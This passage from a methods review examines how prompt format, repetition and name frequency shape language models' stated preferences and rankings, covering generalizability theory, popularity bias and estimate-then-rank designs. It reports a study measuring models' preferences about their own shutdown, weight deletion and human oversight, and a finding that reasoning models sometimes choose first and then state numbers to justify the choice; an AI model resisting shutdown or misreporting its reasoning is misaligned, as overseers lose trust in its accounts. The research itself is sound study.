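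Peter and colleagues warn that such omissions could narrow public debate. But their prompts may have contributed to the omissions by asking for a "concrete" solution, often in a single sentence. A model that rates economic reform as important could still leave it out of a one-sentence answer about the best concrete step.

Peter and colleagues also had the four models brainstorm as many different solutions as possible before answering. This made renewable energy less dominant and brought back some of the missing topics, but alternative economic systems and social approaches remained rare, and clean transportation became less common. If economic reform came up in the brainstorming but not in the final answers, that would suggest the models gave it low priority rather than failed to recall it. The researchers analyzed only the final answers, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

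A researcher could ask a model for three world problems, then for 50, and then have it compare named and unnamed problems in pairs. If a problem appears only on the long list, the model can recall it but listed others first. If a problem is on neither list but beats problems from the short list in the comparisons, the model probably omitted it because it failed to recall it.

Each question should go in a new conversation. Pew Research Center reports that people answering an open question are much more likely to mention ideas from earlier closed questions, and a model that can see the earlier questions might do the same. Some of the unnamed problems should come from an outside source, such as a table of deaths by cause, because a list built from models' own answers would leave out any problem that none of them named.

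## One set of outcomes measured in five formats

Studies that use different formats usually also use different models and different items, which makes it hard to tell why their results disagree. Research on how language models would prefer to be treated has this problem. *Utility Engineering* found coherent preferences, while *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) found them in only 10.4% of 48 combinations of model and outcome type. In 54.2% of the combinations, it found no sign that the model was making a trade-off.

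Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and the outcomes the same and varied only the format. The 15 outcomes concern a model's own treatment, such as shutdown, deletion of its weights, human oversight, repetitive work, free time and memory between conversations. Hung put them to eight models in five formats, with five repeats, for a total of 11,400 scored elicitations:

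- Forced choice: the model picks the state of the world it would prefer from two descriptions, as in *Utility Engineering*.
- Numbered ramp: in a game from *Beyond Mimicry*, the model answers 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. Its stated goal is to maximize points, but answering 3 also brings an unpleasant outcome with a severity from 0 to 10. The score is the severity at which the model stops taking the three points.
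- Verbal ramp: the same game describes severity in words. The wording comes from Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, whose scale ran from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" pain.
- Exchange rate: the model states how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another.
- Self-prediction: the model predicts which of two outcomes it is about to choose.

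These scores have different units, so Hung standardized them, giving each model's scores in each format the same mean and spread. The standardized scores therefore show only how models order and space the outcomes, not whether one model accepts everything more readily than another.

### How generalizability theory divides up the variation

Hung analyzed the scores with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for tests of people. In this theory, a score is one of many that a researcher would have accepted, such as a score from another examiner or another day. Researchers use the theory to estimate how much each of these conditions contributes to the variation in scores, and then to predict how reliable an average over more conditions would be.

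Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, give an example with 20 survivors of a disaster. Two interviewers questioned each survivor, and two raters scored the survivor's anxiety from the interviews. Real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. Interviewers disagreed about which survivors were more anxious, which added 1.82. Similar disagreement between raters added 0.27, and unexplained variation added 1.58. The reliability of a score from one interviewer and one rater is the share of the total that comes from the survivors:

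1.84 / (1.84 + 1.82 + 0.27 + 1.58) = 0.33

Using two interviewers and two raters halves the interviewer and rater terms and cuts the unexplained term by three quarters, which raises reliability to 0.56. A second rater alone would raise it to 0.40, and a second interviewer alone to 0.48. An interviewer who scores everyone a point too high doesn't affect this calculation, because the order of the survivors stays the same.

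In Hung's study, the formats and repeats correspond to the interviewers and raters. The table shows the estimates for the five models in the main analysis.

| Source of variation | What it measures | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The order that models share in every format | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Format by outcome | Changes that a format makes to the shared order | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
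| Model by outcome | A model's differences from the others that persist across formats | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model by format by outcome | A model's differences from the others that vary with the format | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Residual | Changes between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The third and fourth rows measure what sets one model's ordering apart from another's. The share of this variation that depends on the format is 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876, or 87.6%. With f formats and r repeats, the reliability of a model's distinctive ordering is

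0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/f + 0.3279/(f × r))

Five formats with five repeats each give 0.348, and one format with one repeat gives 0.051. Doubling the repeats to ten raises the 0.348 only to 0.378, whereas doubling the formats raises it to 0.516. With a single format, the figure would never exceed 0.124, however many times the question was repeated. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats with five repeats each.

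Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to show why repeating a prompt can give false confidence. Repeated scores from the same model and prompt agreed at about 0.93, but a single score's reliability across prompts and models was 0.74. Five runs raised that reliability to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

### A model's ranking and what sets it apart

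Hung's reliability figures describe how a model differs from other models. Someone who asks a model which problems matter most usually wants the whole ranking, including the part that other models share. The shared order then counts as signal, and changes that a format makes to it count as error. The formula becomes

(0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/f + 0.3279/(f × r))

This gives 0.65 for five formats and five repeats, and 0.21 for one format and one repeat. Reaching 0.80 would take about 11 formats. Hung's statement that a single-format study reproduces about a twentieth of the variance in a model's profile therefore applies only to what is distinctive about the model. The full ranking is more reproducible, but the ranking from one format still poorly predicts the ranking from another.

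The variance for a model's distinctive ordering may also be small because the models mostly agree. Averaged over formats, the orderings of the five models in the main analysis correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.95. Reliability falls when the things being compared are alike, as it would if all 20 survivors were about equally anxious.

### Could scoring errors produce the result?

Each scoring method has its own errors, so some variation would appear to depend on the format even if the format had no effect. To measure how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed set of preferences that determined its answers in every format. The format-dependent share averaged 0.278 in these simulations, with a 95th percentile of 0.365 and a maximum of 0.442. In the real data, it was 0.876.

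Standardization may have exaggerated the real figure. It gives a model's scores the same spread in every format, even when the original answers barely vary. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of the exchange-rate questions with exactly zero, so about a dozen of its 300 answers determined its ordering in that format. After standardization, that ordering counted as much as the one from its forced choices.

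This can't explain the whole result. The format-dependent share stayed at 0.784 or higher when Hung removed any one model, and at 0.813 or higher when Hung removed any one format. It was lowest, at 0.777, when Hung removed four outcomes whose verbal ramp graded something other than intensity, such as probability or delay.

### Agreement within and between kinds of format

Hung also averaged the scores over all eight models and compared the formats in pairs. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, which makes them almost the same measurement. The two ramps correlated at 0.86, but forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numbered ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one.

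With only 15 outcomes, these correlations are imprecise. An approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.01 runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the data don't rule out moderate agreement. But they show that five formats can amount to about three independent ones, and that adding another ramp would do little to test whether a ranking holds in other formats.

The negative correlation may come from a scoring mistake. Hung set up every score so that a higher value meant more willingness to accept the outcome, and predicted that all ten correlations between formats would be positive. Two were negative, and both involved the verbal ramp. Hung had written that ramp's wording for pleasant outcomes, and acknowledges that a reversed score for that format could produce the negative results.

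A mistake that reversed the whole verbal ramp is unlikely, because correcting it would change the ramp's correlation with the numbered one from 0.86 to −0.86. A mistake that affected only some outcomes, or both ramps, is harder to rule out. Hung wrote new wording, saying that the original study had none for pleasant outcomes, but Keeling and colleagues did publish a verbal prompt for pleasure, with a scale that ended at "exhilarating". A replication could adapt that prompt.

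The rules of the game could also explain the disagreement, even if the model makes no mistakes. In the published prompts, unpleasant outcomes come with answer 3 and pleasant ones with answer 2, so the model must give up a point to get a pleasant outcome. A model that only maximizes points always answers 3. It accepts shutdown and turns down free time, so its scores suggest that it accepts shutdown more readily than free time. In a forced choice, the same model could prefer free time. Maximizing points as instructed would therefore make the two ramps agree with each other and disagree with forced choice.

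Meyer and colleagues recommend varying which option is the risky one in gambling tasks, much as researchers swap the options in pairwise comparisons. Moving the three points from answer 3 to answer 1 in half of the prompts would reveal a habit of answering 3. It wouldn't reveal whether the model is following the instruction to maximize points, so a researcher should also try the game without that instruction.

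### Which outcomes gave consistent results

Hung also calculated reliability separately for each outcome. Human oversight scored 0.894 and was the only outcome above 0.80. Criticism (0.769) and the properties of a successor model (0.746) came next, and 11 of the 15 outcomes scored below 0.50.

A high figure means that the differences between models were similar in every format, not that the models wanted more oversight. Four outcomes scored zero: deletion of the model's weights, a reduction in computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory between conversations. A zero doesn't mean the models were indifferent to an outcome. Weight deletion had the largest format-dependent variation between models of any outcome, so the models differed considerably on it, but how they differed changed with the format.

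The figures for individual outcomes are also uncertain because they come from only five models. Shavelson and Webb call such variance estimates the "Achilles heel" of the theory. In Kishore's simulation with three models, the 95% interval for the variance between models ran from 0.020 to 4.136, about a 200-fold range. Human oversight had the highest of 15 imprecise estimates, and the highest is likely to be too high, so this result needs to be replicated with more models.

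### Refusals depend on the format

Models gave usable answers to 71.9% of the exchange-rate questions and refused 8.6%. They gave usable answers to 92.3% of the verbal-ramp questions. Most refusals came from Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 18.4% of all questions, while no other model refused more than 1.3%. These figures imply that Claude refused more than half of the exchange-rate questions but less than a tenth of the others. When Claude gave a usable exchange rate, it was always zero, which may have been another way to decline to give a rate.

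Wording alone can also change how often a model refuses. In the game designed by Keeling and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 14% of runs when the penalty was "very intense" pain and in 78% when it was "extremely intense" pain. It refused in only 8% when the penalty was "excruciating" pain, the top of the scale, so refusals did not simply increase with severity.

Letting models answer freely may make them refuse more often. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 16 open-weight models, most of them small and now old, classify texts while playing people of different backgrounds. The models refused more often when they could answer freely than when they had to pick a label. Refusals also varied by task, averaging 14.7% when models judged whether a text was offensive and 1.4% when they judged whether one sentence followed from another.

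Hung's exchange-rate questions were both open-ended and sensitive, so the study can't show which feature caused the refusals. An example of such a question would be how many deaths from terrorism are as bad as one death from malaria. If a model refused only the comparisons that involved terrorism, deleting its refusals would leave little or no data for ranking terrorism.

### The three missing models

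Hung's method needs a score for every combination of model, format, outcome and repeat. Of the 3,000 scores, 158 were missing, mostly from Hermes 3 70B and Claude. Hung therefore left Hermes, Claude and Llama 3.1 70B out of the main analysis.

The three excluded models generally resembled the other models less than the five remaining models resembled each other. For example, the correlation between Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.13. Including the three models would raise the reliability figures if these differences were genuine and stable across formats, but not if they came from unusable answers.

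Other statistical methods can use incomplete data. When Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated scores at random, none of the variance estimates from a mixed model changed by more than 0.001. But Hung's missing data were not random, and no method can recover an ordering from a model that gave the same exchange rate every time. A reanalysis could still include Claude's answers in the other four formats.

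### From a model's treatment to world problems

The four formats researchers would most naturally use for world problems are pairwise choices, Likert ratings, budgets and open-ended lists. Hung scored only the first of these, so the study's figures of 11 formats for a full ranking and 38 for a distinctive one don't apply directly to world problems.

The formats might agree better on world problems if they measured more similar things. Kishore notes that if rewording a question changes what it measures, the result is a different measure, not another version of the same one. By that standard, asking a model what it prefers and asking whether it will break the rules of a game to get it may be different measures. "Which problem is more important?" and "How important is this problem, from 1 to 5?" are closer in meaning. Budgets and lists differ more from these two questions, since a budget also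 depends on returns to spending and a list on what the model recalls.

The items also matter because world problems can differ enormously in size, which would strengthen the shared order and make a full ranking more reliable. Changing the surrounding task, which Hung kept constant, would add more variation. When Trhlik and colleagues had models compare 15 countries on traits such as culture and democracy, changing the task significantly changed the models' choices in 37% of 300 tests.

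Models can also contradict themselves on public spending. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) presented nine scenarios both as a yes-or-no vote on a tax and as an open question about the highest acceptable tax. Claude Haiku's median answers to the open question ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year. Yet it always voted for a tax of $3,000, even though the vote assumed a lower income than the open question did. Haiku's open answers were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before naming a figure. These results concern amounts, so Haiku could still have ranked the scenarios in the same order in both formats.

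Even if all formats agreed on the ranking, they could share the same error. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated scores, which still had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings. If salience raised terrorism's rank in every format, generalizability theory would treat that effect as part of the reliable signal. Detecting it would require running the regression on magnitude and mentions separately for each format.

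### Two models with the same starting weights

Comparing two of Hung's models, Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 70B, could show how post-training affects preferences, because different companies turned the same base model into these two assistants. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) describe training Hermes on about 390 million tokens (pieces of text) of example conversations, after removing refusals and badly formatted answers.

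The two models' orderings of the 15 outcomes had a correlation of only 0.05. Llama's ordering had correlations of between 0.57 and 0.60 with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have different base models. Taken at face value, this suggests that post-training influenced the ordering more than the shared base model did.

But Hermes gave usable answers to only 37.1% of calls. More than half of its answers had the wrong format, and about a third of its responses hit the length limit. Its correlation with every other model was 0.26 or lower, as one would expect if much of its measured ordering were noise. Noise lowers a correlation according to the formula

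measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If Hermes's ordering had a reliability of 0.1 and Llama's had 0.7, even identical preferences would produce a measured correlation of only about 0.26. These reliabilities are illustrative, but they show why a correlation of 0.05 is weak evidence that the two models' preferences differ.

Hung proposes repeating the comparison with a higher length limit. That would test more fairly whether two kinds of post-training lead to different orderings, but it wouldn't show how either one changed the original ordering. Measuring that change would also require testing the Llama 3.1 base model, in formats it can answer without having learned to follow instructions.

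## Famous names: how training-text frequency affects a model's choices

The developers of most models keep the training text secret, so outsiders can't check whether those models favor the names that appear most often in it. The developers of the OLMo models publish theirs, which lets researchers compare how often a name appears in the pretraining text with the models' answers.

### Counting 2,000 names

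Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They took 5,000 random Wikidata entries for each of five types: people, places, organizations, works of art and products. They counted the mentions of each entry in the training text, including mentions by alternative names, and kept the 200 least mentioned and the 200 most mentioned of each type.

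They then asked both models about popularity in two formats:

- Score: the model rates the popularity of one name from 0 to 1,000, without explanation. The final score is the average of three answers.
- Pairwise comparison: the model says which of two names is more popular and briefly justifies its choice. The majority of three answers decides each comparison, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a ranking.

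The table shows rank correlations with the number of mentions, averaged over the five types.

| Source of the ranking | All 400 names | 200 least mentioned | 200 most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, score | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 7B model, pairwise | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 32B model, score | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 32B model, pairwise | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

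The correlations in the first column are high partly because the sample leaves out all moderately famous names. A ranking that put the 200 famous names above the 200 obscure ones, but ordered each group at random, would have a correlation of 0.75. Within each group, the models' rankings correlated much less with exposure.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia page views. Their figures can't establish this, because all of them are correlations with exposure. The larger model's pairwise ranking correlated with exposure slightly better than page views did, but the paper doesn't report how well that ranking correlated with page views.

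The result is limited evidence about priorities because the prompts asked what was "more popular". How often people write about something is close to what "popular" means, so a model that chose whatever appeared more often in its training text was giving nearly the right answer. It might not treat popular things as important. Replacing "more popular" with "more important" in the same prompts would test that.

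The pairwise format also had two advantages unrelated to forced choice. First, it used far more prompts. Each name was compared with 399 others, and the total of about 4.8 million prompts implies that each pair appeared three times in each order for every model. That makes nearly 2,400 prompts per name, compared with three for the score. Second, the model could explain its choice in the pairwise format, while the score prompt forbade explanation. Fitting the pairwise ranking to only a few comparisons per name, without explanations, would test the two formats more fairly.

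Li and Shi tested each model's knowledge of a set of entities, then had it choose which of two entities it recognized better. A model's ranking had a correlation of about 0.6 with how many of the 36 models recognized each entity, but about zero with its own test results on the entities it had knowledge of. Rankings from three companies' models agreed with each other at about 0.90. The near-zero correlation may be partly due to the method, since a model's test results vary less among entities it has knowledge of. Still, fame seems to have influenced the answers, even though the question was about each model's own recognition.

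### Changing how often something appears

Famous things differ from obscure ones in many ways, so a correlation with exposure doesn't show that exposure causes a choice. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed those other differences by inventing 50 matched pairs of people and continuing to train three small models on text about them. The two people in each pair shared four facts, and the researchers varied how often the text linked one of those facts to one person rather than the other.

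As exposure became more uneven, each model more strongly favored the person whom the text had linked to the fact more often. On a scale based on log probabilities, the preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral 3, from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama 3.2. Uneven exposure therefore caused the preference, but the size of the effect varied greatly between models. The experiment changed how often a person appeared with a particular fact, not just how often the name appeared. For world problems, how often "terrorism" appears near "urgent threat" might matter more than how often it appears at all.

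Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, varied how often names appeared in the training text. They trained small models from scratch on ordinary text and a few example comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. Ordinary text mentions some countries far more often than others. In the training text of the OLMo-2 models, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million.

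Early in training, the small models mostly chose whichever country they had seen more often. They then chose by position in the prompt, and finally learned to choose by area if the text contained enough examples. When Chan and colleagues selected ordinary text that mentioned every country about equally often, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker. Selecting text this way also changes its subject matter, as they acknowledge, so frequency may not account for the whole difference.

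The same order appeared in OLMo-2 32B, a base model that Chan and colleagues tested at many points in its training. At the first point, after 9 billion tokens, relative frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. Later in training, other predictors did better on most versions, but the small models kept some of the preference and were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

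A preference for frequent names can therefore arise without post-training. The preference probably faded because choosing by area predicted the training text better. Training may not weaken it in the same way for questions about priorities, since people who write about world problems disagree about which matters most.

### Famous wrong answers

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* varied the fame of the wrong answers to 12,210 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers chose among them by Wikipedia page views to create six conditions. The table shows averages over four sets of questions and 22 models, each with at most 32 billion parameters. The correlation is between answering correctly and the popularity of the chosen option, so it is negative when wrong choices are more popular than right ones.

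| Condition | Options other than the right answer | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three at random | 42.5% | −0.29 |
| Popular trap | The three most famous, all more famous than the right answer | 43.8% | −0.88 |
| Gradient | Three of decreasing fame, all more famous than the right answer | 42.4% | −0.75 |
| Direct contest | The most famous and two of medium fame | 40.1% | −0.57 |
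| Reverse | Three less famous than the right answer | 43.3% | +0.19 |
| None of the above | The most famous and the two least famous; "None of the above" is right | 14.5% | −0.48 |

The design of the popular trap largely guarantees the correlation of about −0.88 that is the main evidence of popularity bias. All three wrong options are more famous than the right one, so any mistake counts as a choice of a more famous option, even if the model guessed. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, Falcon-7B got 26.1% right in this condition, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but its correlation was still −0.87.

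The switch to a positive correlation in the reverse condition also follows from the design, because every mistake there means choosing a less famous option. The correlation is probably so small because some questions lacked three less famous candidates, so the researchers used the baseline options for those questions.

Accuracy is a cleaner measure, and on average it was slightly higher in the popular trap than in the baseline. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MuSiQue, for example, rose from 44.9% to 45.5%. But the researchers point out that very famous names can be easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. This may be why Phi-2's accuracy on EntityQuestions, another of the four sets, rose from 45.5% to 67.9%. A model could therefore favor famous names without losing accuracy if those names were also easier to reject.

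Larger commercial models lost accuracy on MuSiQue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%, and o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%. With 874 questions, drops of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

But the published figures for these models contradict each other. Claude was right 58.7% of the time in the popular trap, where the two most famous options are both wrong, so it can have chosen one of those two at most 41.3% of the time. The paper reports 50.5%. Gemini's figures conflict in the same way. Until someone finds the error, the drops in accuracy are only tentative evidence.

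In the "none of the above" condition, wrong options can be compared with each other. In one breakdown, models chose "None of the above" 11% of the time, the most famous name 34% of the time, and the two least famous names the remaining 55%. The most famous name therefore received 38% of the choices that went to a name, compared with the 33% expected if fame made no difference. This suggests that models modestly favor famous names, though the most famous name may sometimes have been the more plausible answer.

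### Does preference training change the pull of fame?

The same paper reports that preference training doesn't reduce popularity bias, because Zephyr-7B has the same correlation in the popular trap (−0.87) as Mistral-7B, the model it was built from. But Falcon also had that correlation, even though its answers were nearly random, so this comparison could hardly have detected a difference.

The accuracy figures are also inconclusive. Replacing random wrong options with famous ones raised Zephyr's accuracy more than Mistral's on MuSiQue (4.0 points versus 1.9) but less on EntityQuestions (8.5 versus 10.2).

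*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) found that preference training can move choices away from the most obvious name. Parikh tested three open model families at each stage of training, using lists of three brands. Each list included the brand that most current models name first in a category, such as Nike for running shoes, and the one they most often pick when giving advice, such as Brooks.

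Supervised fine-tuning left the choice between these two brands roughly the same as in the base model. Preference optimization then raised the probability of choosing the advised brand over the obvious one by 11 to 24 percentage points. In one of the three families, OLMo 3 7B, the brands in the model's generated answers didn't shift until reinforcement learning, so it is less certain which stage caused the change in that family.

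Among the 260,000 pairs of answers in OLMo 3's preference data, Parikh found only three in which the preferred answer recommended one of the advised brands. Parikh suspects the change comes from the preferences of the models that judged which answers were better. If so, post-training could change how a model ranks world problems even when the training examples never compare them.

### Brand tests on current models

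The obvious and advised brands came from Parikh's autumn 2026 test of 102 models on 42 categories. When asked just to name a brand, a model gave its own usual answer 89% of the time. When asked to recommend a brand and then say which it would pick, it picked its usual brand only 31% of the time. The most common brand across models changed in 26 of the 42 categories, for example from Chrome to Firefox and from Google to DuckDuckGo.

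The usual brand still appeared in 83% of the models' recommendation lists. When it did, the model picked it 37% of the time, compared with the 30% expected from picking at random from the list. Fame thus seems to have helped a brand get listed much more than it helped the brand get chosen. If the same holds for world problems, fame would distort an open-ended list more than a comparison in which the researcher supplies both problems.

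Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, found a similar contrast in the Italian market. They first asked three models for recommendations, with web search on and off. Among the brands the models mentioned, a brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred, and turning on web search made no difference. Popular brands may also be better, so this result alone can't separate fame from quality.

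Monaco and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked five product pages for each of 24 questions. They changed only the names on one page. With its real brand and product names, the page ranked 0.44 places higher than with invented ones. Even with a less popular real brand and an invented product, it ranked 0.19 places higher than with an invented brand. But replacing that brand with one at least four times as popular raised the page only another 0.05 places, which was not statistically significant.

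Whether a brand appeared in the models' training text at all therefore affected their choices more than how famous it was. Most lists of world problems include only problems that appear in that text, so differences in fame might have little effect once the prompt describes each problem fully. A recently identified disease could still be at a disadvantage if the training text doesn't cover it.

A name matters more when nothing else separates the options. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models sets of ten skincare products with the same price, rating and description. One product in each set had a real brand and the other nine had invented ones. The models never recommended an invented brand. A brand's reputation is a reasonable way to break a tie, so choosing the known brand isn't necessarily a mistake. A prompt that lists world problems by name alone resembles this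 experiment more than the one with full product pages.

### Dividing out fame

The researchers who built the popular trap also propose a correction called PopDebias. It treats the probability that a model gives an option as the product of two parts:

probability ∝ popularity prior × belief without the influence of popularity

Dividing by the prior should leave the belief. In practice, PopDebias multiplies each probability by a weight that falls as popularity rises,

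weight = 1 − k × (option's popularity / highest popularity among the options)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The strength k varies between questions. The table shows the paper's worked example, in which k is 0.732 and C is the right answer.

| Option | Popularity | Model's probability | Weight | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
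| C | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The correction changes the model's answer from A to C. A final step moves all four probabilities closer to 25%, which lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change their ranking.

The method sets k by learning from a small sample of questions with known answers. It predicts how much more popular the model's choice is than the right answer, using features such as the model's confidence and the popularity of its choice.

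PopDebias raised average accuracy in the popular trap from 43.8% to 75.8%, but always choosing the least famous option would score 100% in this condition, with no need to read the questions. The gain with random wrong options, from 42.5% to 49.6%, is more informative. Even there, a penalty on fame has an advantage, because about half the right answers in MuSiQue and EntityQuestions have popularity scores below 0.1.

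Correcting for fame removes useful information when fame is correlated with the right answer. Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithm of a country's area and the logarithm of its number of mentions. A penalty on fame would help a model choose Brazil over France as the larger country, even though France is mentioned three times as often, but it would also count against many large countries.

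The regression from the start shows how this could affect a priority ranking. Let M and F be the logarithms of magnitude and mentions, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their correlation. If a model's scores follow

score = b × M + c × F

then fitting the scores to fame alone gives a slope of c + b × r. Removing everything that fame predicts leaves b × (M − r × F).

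If the model ignores fame (c = 0) and r = 0.62, its corrected scores are b × (M − 0.62 × F). The correction therefore introduces a bias against fame, so the more famous of two equally large problems ranks lower.

Subtracting only c × F avoids this, but c has to come from the full regression because a priority ranking has no correct answers for PopDebias to learn from.

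## Estimating quantities before ranking

A researcher can rank problems by size by asking a model to estimate a number for each one, then sorting the numbers with a program. This rules out cycles and position bias, because the model never compares problems. A problem's fame can distort the ranking only by distorting the model's estimates. The method also needs fewer prompts. Ranking fifteen causes of death takes 15, instead of the 210 needed to show every pair in both orders.

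### Choices that contradict the model's own numbers

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues compared models' direct choices between two items with the rankings implied by the models' own numerical estimates. They tested ten open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters on ten sets of items: chemical elements by atomic number, buildings and mountains by height, cities and countries by population, rivers by length, stadiums by capacity, universities by enrollment, chili peppers by heat, and people by social-media followers. Most sets contained about 1,000 well-known items. They split each set into a larger and a smaller half and paired every item with one random item from each half, so the pairs included both close and easy comparisons.

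Each pair appeared in 12 prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller, each with the items in both orders. The researchers also asked for every item's number in three wordings and kept the answer that the model produced with the most confidence. They then calculated three measures:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of direct choices that are right.
- Numerical accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model's own numbers put the two items in the right order.
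- Internal consistency is the share of direct choices that agree with the model's own numbers.

Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy, so models often chose wrongly when their own numerical estimates would have given the right answer. The smallest models chose barely better than chance. Larger models chose better, but not always because their estimates were more accurate. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had more accurate estimates than some much larger models, but their choices often contradicted those estimates.

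The scoring favored the numerical estimates. When a reply contained several numbers, the parsing program kept the one closest to the truth. Each of the 12 choices was also scored separately, which penalizes position bias that averaging over both orders would mostly cancel. The comparison therefore shows that a model's estimates are more accurate than its single choices, but their advantage may be smaller over a ranking built from many choices in both orders.

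### Four influences on a choice

In these data, the more famous item was the larger one in 68% of country pairs and 61% of river pairs, so a model that guessed by fame would often seem to know the answer. To separate the two, Lehmann and colleagues recorded four yes-or-no features for each comparison:

- whether the larger item was also the more famous, judged by page views
- whether the larger item came first in the prompt
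- whether the larger item's name was more closely associated with words such as "longest" than the smaller item's name was
- whether the model's own numbers put the pair in the right order

Four such features have 16 combinations. For each prompt wording, the researchers counted the comparisons in the rarest combination and sampled that many from each of the others. In the resulting subset, each feature holds in half of the comparisons and varies independently of the rest. Balancing discards a lot of data. For Qwen3 32B, it left 4,800 of 22,872 city comparisons but only 90 of 4,704 country comparisons.

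The effect of a feature is its risk ratio, which is the model's accuracy when the feature holds divided by its accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose a model gets 350 of 500 choices right when the larger item is more famous, and 280 of another 500 right when the larger item is less famous. The ratio is 0.70 / 0.56 = 1.25. A model with accuracies of 94% and 80% would have the same 14-point gap but a ratio of only 1.18, so ratios aren't directly comparable between models.

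The last two columns of the table show what the published ratios would mean for a model that was right 60% of the time overall.

| Feature | Risk ratio | Accuracy when it holds | Accuracy when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in the prompt | Up to about 2 | 80% | 40% |
| Model's own numbers | About 1.5 in the largest models | 72% | 48% |
| Popularity | 1.1 to 1.25 | 63% to 67% | 57% to 53% |
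| Word association | 1.05 to 1.15 | 61% to 64% | 59% to 56% |

Some models favor the second item, so the researchers inverted any ratio below 1 for order. In the table, order therefore "holds" when the larger item is in the position the model favors.

The popularity ratio measures a model's tendency to treat famous things as bigger, rather than to name them more often. Half the prompts ask for the smaller item, so a model that always named the famous one would gain on some prompts and lose about as much on the others. The ratio could therefore miss the simple preference for frequent names that Chan and colleagues found early in training.

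A model that doesn't know the populations of countries can reasonably treat fame as a sign of size. This would work badly for the five American causes of death in the report's first table, because the deadlier cause receives more coverage in only one of the ten possible pairs, homicide and terrorism.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried to predict each choice from order, popularity and word association alone. These predictions were right for 59% to 70% of choices, depending on the model. For the smallest models, they were more accurate than predictions based on the model's own numerical estimates. The larger models' choices tended to match their estimates when the two values were far apart, which is when even rough estimates rank them correctly.

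### Estimate-then-rank and reason-then-choose

Estimate-then-rank is easy to confuse with reason-then-choose. In estimate-then-rank, the model gives each number in a separate prompt and a program ranks the results. In reason-then-choose, the model writes out its reasoning, which may include numbers, and then chooses an option itself, so the options' order or fame can influence its choice.

Lehmann and colleagues tested reason-then-choose on three Qwen3 models. Reasoning raised pairwise accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and internal consistency by about as much. It made the effects of order, popularity and word association negligible in the two larger models, but order still had a strong effect in the smallest.

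The models fell short of the near-100% consistency expected if they had simply recalled both numbers and compared them. In a sample of the reasoning, the researchers found many cases in which the model seemed to choose first and then state numbers that justified the choice, though they don't report how many.

However, some of the inconsistency arose because estimates became more accurate during reasoning. When asked directly, Qwen3 32B estimated Mount Davis at 2,160 meters and Grand Colombier at 1,686. While reasoning about which was lower, it estimated them at about 1,482 and 1,547 meters and correctly chose Mount Davis. Both new estimates were closer to the true heights of 979 and 1,534 meters, but the choice counts as inconsistent because it contradicts the direct estimates.

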